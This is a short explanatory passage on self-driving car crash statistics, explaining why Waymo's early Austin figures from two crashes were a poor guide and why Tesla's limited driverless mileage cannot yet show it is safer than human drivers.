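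Results from one city may not apply to another. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The early figure was a poor guide, and figures from the first months in another city would be too. None of Waymo's cities in these comparisons has much snow, and the published rates exclude motorways.

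Other companies' crash rates are mostly unknown because they do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla, which relies on cameras, had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would average about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance. An average human driver would have a 57 per cent chance of covering it without an injury crash, so even if Tesla's cars had none, that would not show they were safer.
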